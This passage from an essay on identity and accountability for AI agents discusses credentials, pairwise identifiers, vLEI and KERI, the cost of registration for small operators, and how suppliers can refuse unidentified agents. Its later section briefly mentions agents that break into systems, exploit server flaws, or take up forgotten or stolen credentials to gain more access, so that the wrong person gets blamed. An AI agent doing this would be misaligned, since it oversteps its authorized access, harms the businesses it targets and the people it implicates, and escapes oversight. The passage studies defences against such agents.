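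A credential can undo this protection if it contains the person's name. Selective disclosure, which Acta records also allow, lets the agent show that its user is over 18 and keep the other fields hidden. However, the field hashes and the issuer's signature stay the same each time, so two services could compare them and recognize the credential. The issuer can prevent this by supplying a batch of credentials that the agent uses once each. Some newer signature methods let the agent prove that it has a valid signature without revealing the signature.

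A person using a random-looking identifier can still be held accountable if the issuer knows who they are. The airline would hold a signed booking from that identifier, and a court could order the issuer to name the person. The issuer would then hold a list linking identifiers to people, which thieves and governments would want, so the law should limit who can demand access and how long the issuer keeps it.

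AUDIT has the same problem with its trace identifiers. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting them so that only certain auditors can read them, or using a separate one for each service where nobody needs to link the records. They also suggest replacing the list of earlier participants with a meaningless string when a request leaves a company. Even a log that contains only hashes reveals when something happened, which could matter if a company's orders are rare and large.

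If an agent using pairwise identifiers cheats supplier B, B cannot warn supplier C by passing on the identifier, because C knows the agent by a different one. Pairwise identifiers also weaken KERI's defence against equivocation, because B's and C's watchers have no common log to compare. They still make sense for a private person, but suppliers can reasonably ask a company that wants 40,000 euros of goods on credit to use an identifier that other suppliers know.

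### The burden on small operators

Registration costs money and takes time. A large company can add a vLEI to the paperwork it already has, but a developer with one agent may have no registered company. Only organizations and people acting in business can get an LEI, so private individuals can't use one. If suppliers accept only agents with expensive credentials, small operators may have to work through a large platform and accept its fees and rules.

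Suppliers can reduce the burden by asking for more evidence only as the amount rises. B might accept a 50-euro order from any agent with a certificate for its domain, which Let's Encrypt issues for free, but require a vLEI or a qualified seal for a 40,000-euro order. KYA-OS's first level also reduces the burden by letting companies start with their existing tokens.

B can also ask for payment in advance. It then doesn't need to know whom to sue for the price, and a small operator can buy without registering anywhere. But an agent that changes medical records or sends messages to thousands of people can do harm that no deposit covers, so even a small operator should have to identify itself before running one.

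A universal register of agents would be harder to justify than rules for particular risks. Hobbyists would have to register their calendar assistants just as banks would have to register their payment agents. The register could also easily fill with entries that point to nothing, as has already happened with the ERC-8004 registry.

### Agents that present no credentials

An ID scheme gives investigators nothing to check if an agent presents no credential, as with the one that broke into WorkOS.

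The best reply is that others can refuse to deal with unidentified agents. B can easily reject any order that lacks a valid credential on the interface through which software places orders. The agent's operator then has a reason to register it, even if no law requires registration. The rule works better if many suppliers adopt it, because otherwise customers who don't want to register will go to B's competitors.

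On an ordinary website, B first has to recognize that a visitor is an agent. NIST notes that businesses may struggle to tell agents from people, especially if users have shared their passwords. Requiring every visitor to prove that they are human would reduce privacy even for people who don't use agents. B can limit the checks to risky steps, such as a large order or a new delivery address.

A refusal also stops only agents that ask for permission. An agent that exploits a flaw in B's server doesn't need B to accept its credential. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that agents can also pick up forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. B's records would then point to the employee whose password the agent used, which is worse than having no name because B could accuse the wrong person.

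Investigators then have to look for evidence outside the identity systems. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers how companies that supply computing power or tools could help make agents visible when no single company controls their deployment. If an agent runs on a rented server or calls a commercial AI model, the supplier probably has an account name, payment details and a record of when the agent was active. Investigators could compare those times with B's logs. This works less well if the operator runs an open-weight model on its own computers, or if the agent uses an account it has stolen.
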